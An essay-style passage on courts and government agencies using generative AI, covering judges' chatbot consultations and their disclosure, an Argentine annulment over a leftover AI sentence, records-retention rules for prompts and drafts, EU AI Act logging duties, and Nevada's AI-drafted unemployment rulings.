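Courts normally give the words of a statute or contract their ordinary meaning. Newsom's main argument in *Snell* was that language models learn from enormous amounts of everyday writing, so they can predict how people use a word in context. In *Deleon* he added that they can handle phrases that no dictionary defines. The models are also free or cheap to use. Surveying the public would take time and money that courts don't have, and researchers who count word uses in large collections of text must choose which texts to include.

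Newsom also thought consulting chatbots could make judges more open. A judge who consults five dictionaries may quote only one and seldom explains the choice. He recommended that judges fully disclose their questions and the answers, and suggested that they try several wordings and models and report the range of results.

Newsom took the objections seriously. Models invent facts, although he thought this mattered less for general questions about meaning than for questions with one specific answer. People with little internet access contribute less to the training data. A judge might also try different models or wordings until one gave the answer he wanted, but Newsom replied that judges can already pick the dictionary that suits them, and that full disclosure makes the abuse harder.

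However, disclosure helps only if it is complete, and an appendix can't show whether it is. A judge could ask forty times and print ten answers. Nothing suggests that Newsom did this, but readers have to take his word for it, because only the account history would show every query.

Other judges have followed Newsom's example. In *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 appeals case in Washington, D.C., a dissenting judge included answers from ChatGPT and cited Newsom. In response, a colleague listed concerns that Newsom had not addressed in *Snell*, including security and privacy.

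### The criticism of chat windows

The Harvard researchers Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman accept that judges will go on using AI tools, but argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the chat window Newsom used is badly suited to legal work. It shows a single answer from a single model, which hides how much the answers vary and may fix the first one in the judge's mind. It also offers no convenient way to save, repeat or compare exchanges. To run his thirty queries, Newsom had to open thirty chats and copy out the results.

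They show what this cost him in *Snell*. In March 2025 they put his trampoline question to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, ten times each.

| Answer to "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Leaning yes | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Leaning no | 0 | 10 |
| No | 0 | 0 |

All ten of GPT-4's answers were on the yes side, and all ten of Gemini's were on the no side. By the Wilson formula, ten out of ten is consistent with a true yes share of 72 to 100 percent, and none out of ten with a share of 0 to 28 percent. The two models therefore differed on this question, at least with the settings tested. A judge who used Google's product that month would have come away with the opposite impression from one who used OpenAI's.

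Gemini 1.5 was a substitute for Bard, which no longer existed, so the result does not show that Newsom misreported Bard's answer, or even that the answer was unusual. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can now know whether more samples in 2024 would have supported him. They also fault him for publishing the answer three months after Google had replaced Bard. That seems less serious than leaving out the date he consulted it. An opinion should record what the judge consulted, even if a newer model exists when the opinion is published, but readers need to know when the judge consulted it.

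As an alternative, they propose ChainForge, a free, open-source program with a visual interface. A user types a question once, chooses the models and the number of repetitions, and can add other wordings. The program shows the answers side by side and exports them to a spreadsheet, or to a timestamped file that others can open in ChainForge to see the same questions and answers. The researchers used it to repeat the *Deleon* experiment, which produced nearly 2,000 words. Newsom had looked for his common core by reading the answers, but the researchers used a method that finds sentences with similar wording and position in different answers and highlights them in the same color.

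A ChainForge file would have filled several gaps in the *Snell* appendix, including the date, but it would not have kept Bard available. ChainForge also queries models through their APIs, not the public apps that Newsom used. The researchers' results table identifies the models only as "GPT-4" and "Gemini 1.5".

They also suspect that judges will consult chatbots mostly in difficult cases, where the usual tools have failed. This was true in *Snell*, where Newsom could not settle the question with dictionaries. In *Deleon*, however, he asked the chatbots even though he thought that combining the dictionary definitions of the two words worked well enough. If the researchers are right, judges will rely on models for the close questions on which the models' answers are least stable.

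### A line left in a judgment

The Argentine case began with a burglary in Esquel, a town in the Patagonian province of Chubut. On June 4, 2025, a judge sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison for breaking into an apartment and taking 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. The prosecution relied on footage from nearby security cameras. A police officer said he recognized Payalef in it, and an expert found a strong resemblance.

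The defense objected that it had never seen formal records of how the police obtained the footage, and that the expert's report carried a later date than the one in the official notice. The judge rejected these objections in point IV of his judgment. A stray sentence immediately above point IV reads, in English, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

Payalef appealed on other grounds, and neither side mentioned the sentence. The three appeal judges noticed it themselves. On October 15, they annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, *PROVINCIA DEL CHUBUT c/ P.R.A*, 2025). They barred the prosecution from showing at the new trial the videos it had failed to play at the first, and sent the file to the province's highest court, which supervises judges, for investigation.

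The leftover sentence showed the appeal judges that the trial judge had used a generative AI assistant on point IV and had not read the result carefully before signing it, but they did not know which assistant he had used or what he had asked. The news site Perfil's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) named ChatGPT in its headline, but the appeal judges made no such finding. Because point IV contained people's names, they suspected that he had also broken the province's confidentiality rules, though he could have added the names afterwards.

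Judge Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion, inferred that he had probably delegated the decision on the two objections, but the sentence leaves more room for doubt. "Re-edited" implies an earlier version, and "without citations" suggests that version contained some. The judge may have written point IV himself and asked the assistant to tidy it, or the assistant may have written both versions. The prompt would probably have shown which happened, but re-running the model without it could not.

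According to the trial record, the judge announced his verdict orally at the end of the trial, so he had reached a result by that date. He said then that he had dealt with the two objections, but gave few details. If the chat had survived with its timestamp, the appeal judges could have seen whether he consulted the assistant before or after that date.

They also found an error that could be spotted without knowing anything about the chatbot. Point IV described the video evidence as "presented and reproduced", but Judge Martín Zacchino pointed out that nobody had played the footage at the trial. An appeals court can correct such a mistake from the trial record, whether a judge or a chatbot made it.

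### The annulment reversed

The prosecutors challenged the annulment, and the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, revoked it on March 13, 2026, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court sent the case back to a new panel in Esquel to decide the objections that Payalef had actually raised, including his complaints about the evidence. Anyone who cites the annulment as a precedent should cite the reversal too. *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) uses the annulment and a second ruling to examine the constitutional limits on judges' use of generative AI.

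The highest court did not dispute that the trial judge had used AI. It held that Chubut's code of criminal procedure allows a court to annul a judgment only if an irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. In its view, the inability to reconstruct how a judge drafted a ruling proves neither. A court reviews the reasons in the judgment, and the law does not require a judge to document the tools used to reach them.

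The two courts also disagreed about Chubut's own AI rules, Plenary Agreement 5435 of 2025. These require judges to supervise and check AI output, protect personal data and ensure that a human makes the decision. Estefanía read the principles of transparency and supervision as requiring judges to state in the judgment what AI help they had received. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut agreed that the rules bind judges, but held that a breach does not by itself invalidate a judgment. The directives that Estefanía summarized contain no express duty to save a prompt, so her reading went somewhat beyond their text.

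The reversal leaves the rules hard to enforce. The highest court required human control to be "real, critical" and to come before the judge issues his decision. If the judge keeps no record, an outsider can seldom tell whether he met that standard. Estefanía said that without the stray sentence, her court would never have discovered the chatbot's use.

### Two American orders withdrawn

In the summer of 2025, two US federal trial judges withdrew or replaced orders that contained invented material. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers then told him that his opinion quoted passages that did not appear in the decisions he cited. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel mentioned Neals's case as the nearest foreign example it had found, but distinguished it because the judge in Payalef's case had used an assistant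 for the reasoning itself. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. The first version named people who were not parties to the case.

The lawyers found these errors by comparing the orders with the cited decisions and the court file, without needing the prompt, the model or proof that anyone had used AI. Both judges explained the errors months later, when Senator Charles Grassley questioned them. Neals said a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft the order.

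Both judges fixed the problem themselves, so no appeals court had to decide whether undisclosed AI use is a ground for reversal. Their letters identified the tools, information the appeal judges in Esquel never had, but a letter written afterwards cannot replace the exchange with the chatbot. This way of catching errors works only when they are visible in the decision. If the intern's research had produced real quotations and a one-sided choice of cases, the lawyers would have had nothing to report.

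### Should anyone see a judge's prompts?

The highest court in Chubut gave the fullest argument for secrecy. Judges deliberate in private, and the province's criminal procedure code protects that privacy. A judge who had to account for every source he used or rejected might hesitate to explore an unpopular idea, and outsiders could use the record to pressure him. The losing party still gets written reasons and can challenge them on appeal. On this view, consulting a chatbot is like reading a book or talking to a colleague, which no court asks a judge to disclose.

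The argument against disclosing a judge's chatbot exchanges is strongest for those that left no trace in the judgment. If a judge asks a chatbot to explain how security cameras keep time, then checks the answer with the expert witness, the parties lose nothing by not seeing the chat.

Written reasons protect the parties partly because writing them forces the judge to work through the case, and that protection is weaker when the assistant supplied the reasons. Nielsen and colleagues make this point and cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome first and then had a model write the justification. The study found that the model's arguments always supported the judge's initial decision, which made errors easier to overlook. A well-written judgment is poor evidence that the judge did the reasoning, because models can write sound arguments for opposite results.

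A party who suspects delegation therefore faces the same difficulty as the Canadian visa applicants. Under the Chubut ruling, the party must show concrete harm, but the exchange that might show it is in the judge's account, if it still exists. Comparing a chatbot to a judge's colleagues is also imperfect, because colleagues share the judge's duty of confidence and a supervisory body can question them. A judge who uses a commercial chatbot sends part of his thinking to a private company, so he has already given up some of the secrecy he would invoke against the parties.

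But a judge can keep a prompt without disclosing it, and much of the argument for secrecy concerns disclosure. A court could require judges to save their exchanges in a sealed file, which only an appeals court or a disciplinary body could open, and only if there was some sign of delegation. Payalef's appeal judges had such a sign but no saved exchange to examine. A sealed file would still make some judges cautious about what they typed, but that seems a modest drawback when the alternative is a retrial or a conviction that nobody can fully check.

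Colombia's Constitutional Court came closer to requiring disclosure in ruling T-323 of 2024, which concerned a Cartagena judge's decision about an autistic child's medical treatment. The judge had asked ChatGPT several questions, including whether autistic children must pay fees for therapy, and printed the questions and answers in his ruling. The Court found no breach of due process, because he had reached his decision and given reasons for it before turning to ChatGPT. It also held that judges who use such tools must disclose that they did so, how far they relied on them and where the results appear, so that the parties can contest them.

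The Cartagena judge disclosed his exchange with the chatbot, which made it much easier for the court to clear him. But the chat text does not show whether he had already made up his mind. As in Esquel, a saved timestamp and an earlier draft would be better evidence of the order of events than the finished ruling.

### What courts require judges to record

The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted one of the stricter policies in July 2025. It applies to the state's district courts and forbids judges to use AI to reach findings or decide cases. Courts must also keep a detailed record of every use of AI, including which tool they used and how a person verified the result.

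Other court systems leave disclosure to the judge. Under guidance for England and Wales, judges may use AI as a secondary tool, remain responsible for whatever they issue, and generally need not describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, also from July 2025, asks judges to consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

| Rule | Must the judge record the use of AI? | Must the judge tell the parties? |
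|---|---|---|
| Kerala High Court policy (2025) | Yes, with the tool and the human check | The logging rule does not require it |
| Colombia's ruling T-323 (2024) | Yes, in effect, because the decision must disclose it | Yes |
| Chubut's Plenary Agreement 5435 (2025), as the province's highest court applied it in 2026 | No | No |
| England and Wales, judicial guidance (2025) | No general duty | No general duty |
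| US federal courts, interim guidance (2025) | No general duty | The judge should consider it |

Even with a log kept under Kerala's rule, the appeal judges in Esquel might not have been able to answer their questions. An entry could name the assistant and state that the judge had reviewed its work, but omit the prompt and the reply. It would at least show that the judge had used the assistant, so someone could ask for the prompt and reply before the account history disappeared.

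All these rules also depend on the person using the tool to follow them. Nielsen and colleagues looked at 20 recent filings to California judges who require lawyers to disclose AI use, and found no disclosures. The sample is small, and perhaps none of the lawyers had used AI. But Neals's intern broke an existing ban without telling him, and someone who ignores a ban is unlikely to fill in a log. A court that wants a dependable record would do better to provide its own tool that saves each exchange automatically.

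## What records law keeps, and what follows when material is gone

Most judges can decide for themselves whether to save a chatbot exchange, but US federal agencies must follow a general law on records. Under the Federal Records Act, an agency must adequately document its decisions, and it may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The National Archives explained how the act applies to AI in memo AC 11.2026, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, dated August 21, 2026. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* cites an official's figure of more than 3.4 million AI users across government that May.

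### When a prompt becomes a record

Information is a record under the act if someone made or received it in the course of government business and it was either preserved by the agency or "appropriate for preservation", because of what it contains or as evidence of what the agency did. Using a chatbot at work therefore does not automatically create a record.

The factors the Archives lists as counting toward record status include whether the agency used the material in official business, relied on it in making a decision, circulated it, built it into its systems, controlled it, or has a legal or business reason to keep it. The Archives does not rank these factors, and it mainly leaves each agency to decide what counts as a record.

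A prompt is likely to be a record if someone saved it in an agency system and either circulated it or used it for official business, not just personal convenience. Much the same rule applies to outputs. In one of the memo's examples, an employee asks an AI system some early questions for a white paper, then changes her topic and never uses the answers. The exchange is probably not a record, even though she turned on the tool's history in case she needed it.

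That history is one kind of audit trail, a log of queries and answers. The Archives says that an agency-wide log does not become a record merely because the AI system retains it. It becomes one if, for example, the agency copies part of it to investigate an employee. This rule works badly for appeals. A routine log may be the only evidence of what a model received, but nobody has a reason to look at it until someone challenges the decision, and by then the system may have deleted it.

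Logs left with a vendor have even less protection. The Archives says that material "passively retained" by a service such as ChatGPT or Claude has not necessarily been "received" by the agency, unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it officially. If Joan Pruitt's caseworker had pasted her medical file into a chatbot and copied out only the letter, the agency might have argued that it never received the rest of the exchange.

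Another example in the memo helps Pruitt. An agency may require staff who answer freedom of information requests to save the prompts they use to search for documents, because it may later have to describe the search in a sworn declaration. The same reasoning applies to a benefit denial, since the agency may have to tell a court which parts of the medical file the model received.

The Archives also says that commercial software such as Gemini and ChatGPT is not a federal record. Software is a record if the agency creates it, pays a contractor to create it, or modifies a commercial product so heavily that the code is unique. The contractor's program in Pruitt's case would probably qualify, but the vendor's model would not. US agencies therefore have no general duty under this law to keep old models, but Canadian departments must obtain every released version of their proprietary software.

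Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* reports that "uses" of commercial AI programs are likely not records. That claim is broader than the National Archives memo, under which the software is not a record but prompts and answers can be.

### The two short schedules

An agency that has a record must find out how long to keep it. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) lists two kinds of short-lived record. Item 010 covers transitory records, which an agency needs for only a short time, generally less than 180 days. The agency may destroy them when it no longer needs them. Item 020 covers intermediary records, which exist only to help create a later record. A machine-written draft looks like an intermediary record, since the caseworker used it to produce the signed letter.

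In the memo, the Archives summarizes item 020 briefly, as covering a record used to create another, which the agency can destroy once the later record exists. The schedule itself is stricter:

- The record must exist for the sole purpose of creating the later one.
- The agency must not need it to meet legal or fiscal obligations, or as evidence of decision-making.
- The agency must keep it until the later record exists or until it has no further business use for it, whichever comes later.

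The same exclusion for legal obligations and evidence of decision-making applies to transitory records. The memo's summary of item 010 mentions financial and legal obligations but omits decision-making. The memo can't override the schedule, because an agency's authority to destroy records comes from the schedule. An official who read only the memo could easily delete evidence of decision-making that should have been kept.

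Under the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023), an agency may treat a draft as intermediary if it has no further use, contains no substantial changes or annotations, and is not needed to document the agency's business. Item 020 does not cover an early version whose comments show how someone reached a decision if the final record omits those comments. Suppose Pruitt's caseworker had typed "relapse in January, but grip still better than last year" beside the draft, then deleted the comment. The agency would have to keep the version with the comment, because the comment shows that she considered the relapse and the letter does not.

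### Pruitt's letter, item by item

The table applies the memo, the schedules and the Archives' regulations to Pruitt's denial. The last column assumes that the agency deletes each item as soon as it has a reasonable argument for doing so.

| Item | Federal record? | How long must the agency keep it? | Gone when the judge takes up the case, after 14 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed letter and medical file | Yes | For the period in the agency's own schedule for case files | No |
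| Request to the model, including the manual passages, if the program saved it | Likely | Under item 020, until the letter is final or business use ends, whichever is later. Longer if it is evidence of the decision | Possibly |
| The same request, if only the vendor stored it | Doubtful | No clear period | Probably |
| Unedited draft | Likely, because the caseworker relied on it | As for the saved request | Possibly |
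| Caseworker's edits and comments | Likely, if they show her reasoning | Item 020 does not cover them if the letter leaves that reasoning out | No, if they show such reasoning |
| A chatbot answer that she read and did not use | Probably not | No period | Probably |
| Contractor's program and system prompt | Likely, as code written for the agency | For the period in the schedule for custom software (GRS 3.1, item 012) | It should survive, but the contractor may have overwritten the March version |
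| Results of tests on the program | Yes | Five years after the agency replaces or ends the system (GRS 3.1, item 011) | No |
| The vendor's model | No | No period | Yes, if the vendor has deleted it or offers no access |

The snapshot name and sampling settings normally appear in the same log as the request, so an agency that deletes the request probably loses them too. The test results should last much longer. They could show whether the program usually dropped the ends of long files, though not what happened in Pruitt's case.

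The regulations make the status of the draft less certain than the table suggests. Under eCFR's *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), an agency must keep a working file, such as a draft, if it went to employees "other than the creator" for an official purpose and contains unique information that helps explain the agency's decision. Pruitt's caseworker showed the draft to nobody, so it meets the first condition only if the program created it and she received it for approval, not if she created it herself by pressing the button. The Archives wrote the rule for human authors, and the memo doesn't explain who the creator of a machine-written draft is.

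### Following the memo and losing the record

An agency could therefore comply with a plausible reading of the memo and still be unable to give a court the whole record, because some of the text that officials considered would be missing. Losing the vendor's model would not leave a gap, because the administrative record consists of materials that officials considered, and nobody at the agency considered the model's weights.

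Text is most easily lost when an agency never saves it. The Archives says that material can be appropriate for preservation even if the agency has no policy of preserving it, and gives reliance in decision-making as a reason. An agency that captures nothing may still conclude that it has nothing to schedule, because most of the memo's examples of records involve material that someone has captured in an agency system. Under the regulations, agencies must keep records that protect the legal rights of people their actions directly affect, treat material as a record when its status is in doubt, and require contractors who perform government functions to deliver the records that document that work.

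Together, these rules support the view that Pruitt's agency must collect the request and the draft from its contractor. I don't expect every agency to read them that way, because the memo leaves the judgment to each agency and gives agencies an argument they can use about material held by vendors.

An agency can also save the text and then delete it as an intermediary record. If the caseworker changed only two sentences of the draft, the letter preserves nearly all of it, but it does not show which pages the program sent to the model. If the agency deletes the request as soon as the caseworker signs, it destroys the only direct evidence of what the model read. Deleting it is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for evidence of decision-making, but a busy records officer may see only a technical file that is no longer needed.

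Records law and the courts can define a record differently, so even a careful agency may delete material that a court later asks for. Suppose the caseworker asked the chatbot whether the rheumatologist's letter mattered, read its answer and rejected it. She never acted on the answer, so the Archives would probably not call it a record, and records law would have allowed the agency to delete it months before a court asked for it. But on the broad reading that the judge in the humanities grants case used in December 2025, the answer could belong in the administrative record because the caseworker considered it.

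The Archives' memo sets no policy on e-discovery, the exchange of electronic evidence in a lawsuit, according to a cover note by the acting chief records officer (Fischer, 2026). An agency therefore can't rely on the memo to justify deleting a prompt that it has a duty to preserve as evidence.

### The Army saves first, King County deletes by default

The Army had issued a stricter rule a year earlier. The U.S. Army chief information officer's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), dated August 26, requires the people responsible for AI systems to retain all user interactions as official records, including prompts and AI-generated content. They must capture inputs, outputs, repeated attempts and feedback.

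The instruction is not entirely consistent, because the Army also tells system owners to identify which parts of an exchange qualify as records, which would be unnecessary if every part did. The most sensible reading is that the system should capture everything first and staff should then classify it and write down their criteria. That order would have helped Pruitt, because the program would have saved the request before anyone decided whether it mattered. The Army does not specifically mention snapshot names, sampling settings or system prompts, though its phrase "all aspects of the AI interaction" may cover them.

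When the U.S. Army shuts down a system, its *Army Records Management for Decommissioning Systems* (2025) requires staff to preserve information from business conducted in that system according to a retention schedule. If the Army replaces an AI tool, it should therefore move the old logs before switching the tool off.

King County, Washington, defines a record more broadly than the National Archives but saves much less than the Army. Under the county's *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (April 2026), prompts and results are public records if they relate to county business. This follows the Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024), which gives the same answer for inputs and outputs. The state's companion advice sheet, *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024), says that no single retention period applies, because the period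 depends on a record's content and function.

In practice, the software deletes most of these records quickly. The county stores exchanges with Microsoft's Copilot Chat for 30 days because it assumes most are transitory, and employees can't retrieve them after that. If an exchange has lasting value, the employee must copy each prompt and answer by hand into another document. Employees can also open the answer in Word, but this takes more steps and leaves out the prompt.

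The county lists drafting and editing among the uses that normally have no retention requirement, but it warns that its 30-day setting does not replace the legal retention periods. An employee who used Copilot to draft a benefit denial would have to recognize within 30 days that this was more than ordinary drafting. If she didn't, the exchange would be deleted before a claimant's 60-day appeal period ended.

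The law firm Schwabe argues in *Navigating the Digital Tide* that Washington law probably doesn't require keeping prompts alone, since they may be equivalent to browser history. It accepts that if an employee uses the output, the output's content determines the retention schedule. The comparison to browser history is reasonable for a prompt asking what a word means, but poor for one containing 150 pages of someone's medical file, because that prompt also determined what information the model lacked.

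An appeal may depend more on what the software does automatically than on how broadly the law defines a record. King County's broad definition favors claimants, but Pruitt would be more likely to find her prompt under the Army's rule.

### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems more directly. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include, under Annex III, systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and systems that help courts interpret facts and apply the law. A system that does only narrow or preparatory work can be exempt from the high-risk class, but a program that reads a medical file and drafts a denial would probably not qualify.

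The act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. If Pruitt's agency were European, the contractor would probably be the provider and the agency the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires | Application date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can automatically log events throughout its life | December 2, 2027 |
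| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation for ten years after the system enters the market or service | December 2, 2027 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | December 2, 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | December 2, 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to an affected person who asks | August 2, 2026, with doubts about its effect before December 2027 |

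The first four dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of the five articles in the table. Systems that are high-risk because they form part of regulated products have until August 2, 2028.

An agency could meet the logging duty without saving Pruitt's prompt. Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification. A log might record that the program produced a draft at 10:14, but not the prompt the program sent to the model. The six-month minimum would also expire eight months before the judge took up Pruitt's case. But Articles 19 and 26 also require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's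 purpose, and a benefits agency could reasonably base that period on how long appeals take. Data protection law may require a shorter period.

The ten-year duty would be of limited use to a claimant because it covers general documents about the system, such as its design and test results, which the provider must keep for national authorities. The provider does not have to keep each prompt or a working copy of the model. The Omnibus requires a provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the act, and makes a breach punishable by a fine. A contractor could use that agreement to ask for exact snapshot names and advance notice of changes, but it is less clear whether the contractor could also obtain archival access for appeals.

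Article 86 is closer to what a claimant wants. SpringLex's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) reproduces the article, which lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An agency can still give this explanation after the vendor retires the model, but only if it recorded what the model did. The agency does not have to reproduce the output.

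Article 86 takes effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps that date, because the Omnibus postponed only three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in none of them. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules for classifying systems. An agency could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

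The act also has an exemption for older systems. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply, the act covers its operators only after a significant change to its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Replacing a retired model with a newer one could be such a change. If courts and regulators decide that it is, an agency that relies on a hosted model may lose the exemption well before 2030, as soon as it replaces a model that its vendor has retired.

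### Litigation holds

Pruitt does not automatically get a remedy when someone breaks a records rule. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that private parties cannot sue under the Federal Records Act to recover records that an official has wrongly removed. Pruitt must therefore rely on the ordinary law of evidence and judicial review.

A litigation hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may be relevant to a lawsuit. In federal courts, a party must preserve such material once it reasonably anticipates litigation, even if a retention schedule would otherwise allow deletion. The duty clearly applies by the time Pruitt sues, but her request for an internal review may trigger it earlier, particularly if her lawyer mentions a lawsuit. A general expectation that some claimants will sue is probably not enough, because the agency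 would then have to preserve material for every denial.

A proper hold would cover the contractor's logs and any vendor account the agency controls. It would also turn off automatic deletion, which in King County's system removes chats after 30 days. It usually would not require the agency to keep the model available, because the vendor controls the weights. But if the vendor announces that it will retire the model while the case is pending, the agency should tell the other side promptly, so the parties can agree on tests or ask the judge for help.

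Courts can also order vendors to preserve data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI was a defendant in that case, but the vendor would not be a party to Pruitt's, and it might have nothing left to preserve by the time she sued.

### Remand and a new hearing

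If the record is too thin for the judge to assess the denial, the judge will usually remand the case, sending it back to the agency for more investigation or explanation. In *Florida Power & Light Co. v. Lorion* (1985), the Supreme Court called this the proper course except in rare circumstances. Missing AI material alone would not make the record too thin in Pruitt's case, though it might if the agency had given her only a score. The judge could still remand her case because the letter ignored the January relapse.

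The Supreme Court gave the agency two choices in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). It can explain its original reason more fully, or it can make a new decision and give new reasons. The first option depends on what the caseworker remembers and what the agency saved. If the agency saved neither the draft nor the request, and the caseworker has handled hundreds of files since, it would do better to make a new decision.

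Remand does not always restore a claimant's payments while the agency reconsiders its decision. Some appeals courts let a faulty decision stand during that time, after weighing how serious the fault is and how disruptive it would be to set the decision aside. Restoring one person's allowance for a few months would cause little disruption, which favors Pruitt.

A new hearing is more appropriate when the missing material was part of an earlier hearing. In Social Security cases, the agency can ask a federal court to send a case back before the agency answers the claimant's complaint, if it shows good cause. A 1980 congressional report gave a lost or inaudible hearing recording, or a missing case file, as examples of good cause. The loss of a model's summary of testimony would be closely comparable if a hearing officer had relied on the summary and the recording was also gone. The comparison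 is weaker for a lost draft of a letter, since the court can still read the evidence and the final reasons. The case for a fresh decision is stronger if the lost material was the main evidence against someone, as it was for the air traffic controllers in *Banks*, who could not retest their samples.

### Sanctions for lost evidence

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit. A judge can act under the rule only if the party lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it and additional discovery cannot restore or replace it. If the contractor has a backup of a lost draft, the judge therefore cannot act under the rule. Re-running the model would not replace the draft, because it would produce a new one.

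If those conditions are met and the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge might, for example, let Pruitt question the caseworker about the draft, or stop the agency from arguing that the model read her whole file. Harsher sanctions require a finding that the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it, and even gross negligence is not enough. With that finding, the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavorable to that party, or enter a default judgment.

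| When the agency deleted the request and draft | Did it have to preserve them for a lawsuit? | Possible consequence under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|---|
| In March, automatically, when the caseworker signed | Probably not | None |
| After Pruitt asked for an internal review | Arguably | Measures to cure any harm, if the judge finds that the duty had begun |
| After she sued, because nobody turned off automatic deletion | Yes | Measures to cure any harm |
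| After she sued, to keep them from her | Yes | A presumption against the agency, or judgment for Pruitt |

Pruitt's actual case falls in the first row, because the program discarded everything in March. She could argue that the agency broke the Federal Records Act, but a violation would not by itself bring her within the rule. The committee that drafted the rule's current version noted that a separate legal duty to keep information does not necessarily create a duty to keep it for a particular lawsuit.

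She would also have to show how the loss harmed her. Losing the draft probably harmed her little, because the letter repeats most of it. The missing request matters much more if the program sent only the first 150 pages, but she may be unable to prove this without the request. A judge can consider that difficulty, since the rule does not always put the burden of proving harm on the person who never had the information. Many agencies will never face the question, because courts reviewing an administrative record seldom allow the discovery that would reveal the loss.

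## Nevada's unemployment appeals: what to save for each decision

Nevada's unemployment agency has bought a Google-run tool that processes the transcript of an appeal hearing and drafts a ruling for a human referee to approve. The agency's director acknowledges that these rulings may end up in court, so it has good reason to use software that automatically saves every prompt and draft. An agency that does this can avoid most disputes over lost material.

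### From the hearing to the ruling

Federal law requires states to offer a fair hearing to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny. In Nevada, referees at the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation hear evidence from both sides and issue a written ruling within 30 days. The pandemic left the department with a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals, and the department began working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025).

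The hearings take place over Zoom, and software transcribes them. Google's tool compares the transcript and the documents with state and federal law and with earlier appeals, then drafts a recommended ruling. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explains that the department chose a general-purpose model that uses material retrieved from a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, rather than planning to train its own. A referee who agrees with the draft signs it; otherwise the referee revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy.

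State officials approved the contract in August 2024. By March 2026 the project's total price was $2.6 million, and the department had spent about $1.1 million of it, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Google may not use the confidential data for other purposes. The data must stay in the continental United States, and the state controls the encryption keys. A governance committee was to check for bias and invented facts, meeting weekly while the department adjusted the tool and quarterly after launch.

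The contract also requires a 90 percent success rate, measured by how often state workers judge a decision correct, though the state wants a somewhat higher rate. At 90 percent, 10,000 appeals would produce 1,000 drafts that state workers consider wrong. If referees caught nine out of ten of those, they would still issue 100 faulty rulings.

The department tested the tool on old appeals. It sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said both problems had been fixed, but either could return if Google replaced the model or the department changed the database. In 2024, Google had not said which model Nevada would use. Gizmodo named Gemini 1.5 Pro as the leader on one legal benchmark at the time, and Google has since withdrawn that generation of models. The earliest test results may therefore describe a different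 model from the one that drafts rulings now.

### Is the tool in use?

The accounts conflict. In May 2025 Carl Stanfield, chief information officer of the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, described the tool to Route Fifty as if referees were already using it. He said it drafted a ruling in two minutes and the referee spent another three to five minutes checking it. In its award entry for the project, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department claimed to have cut decision times by up to 75 percent.

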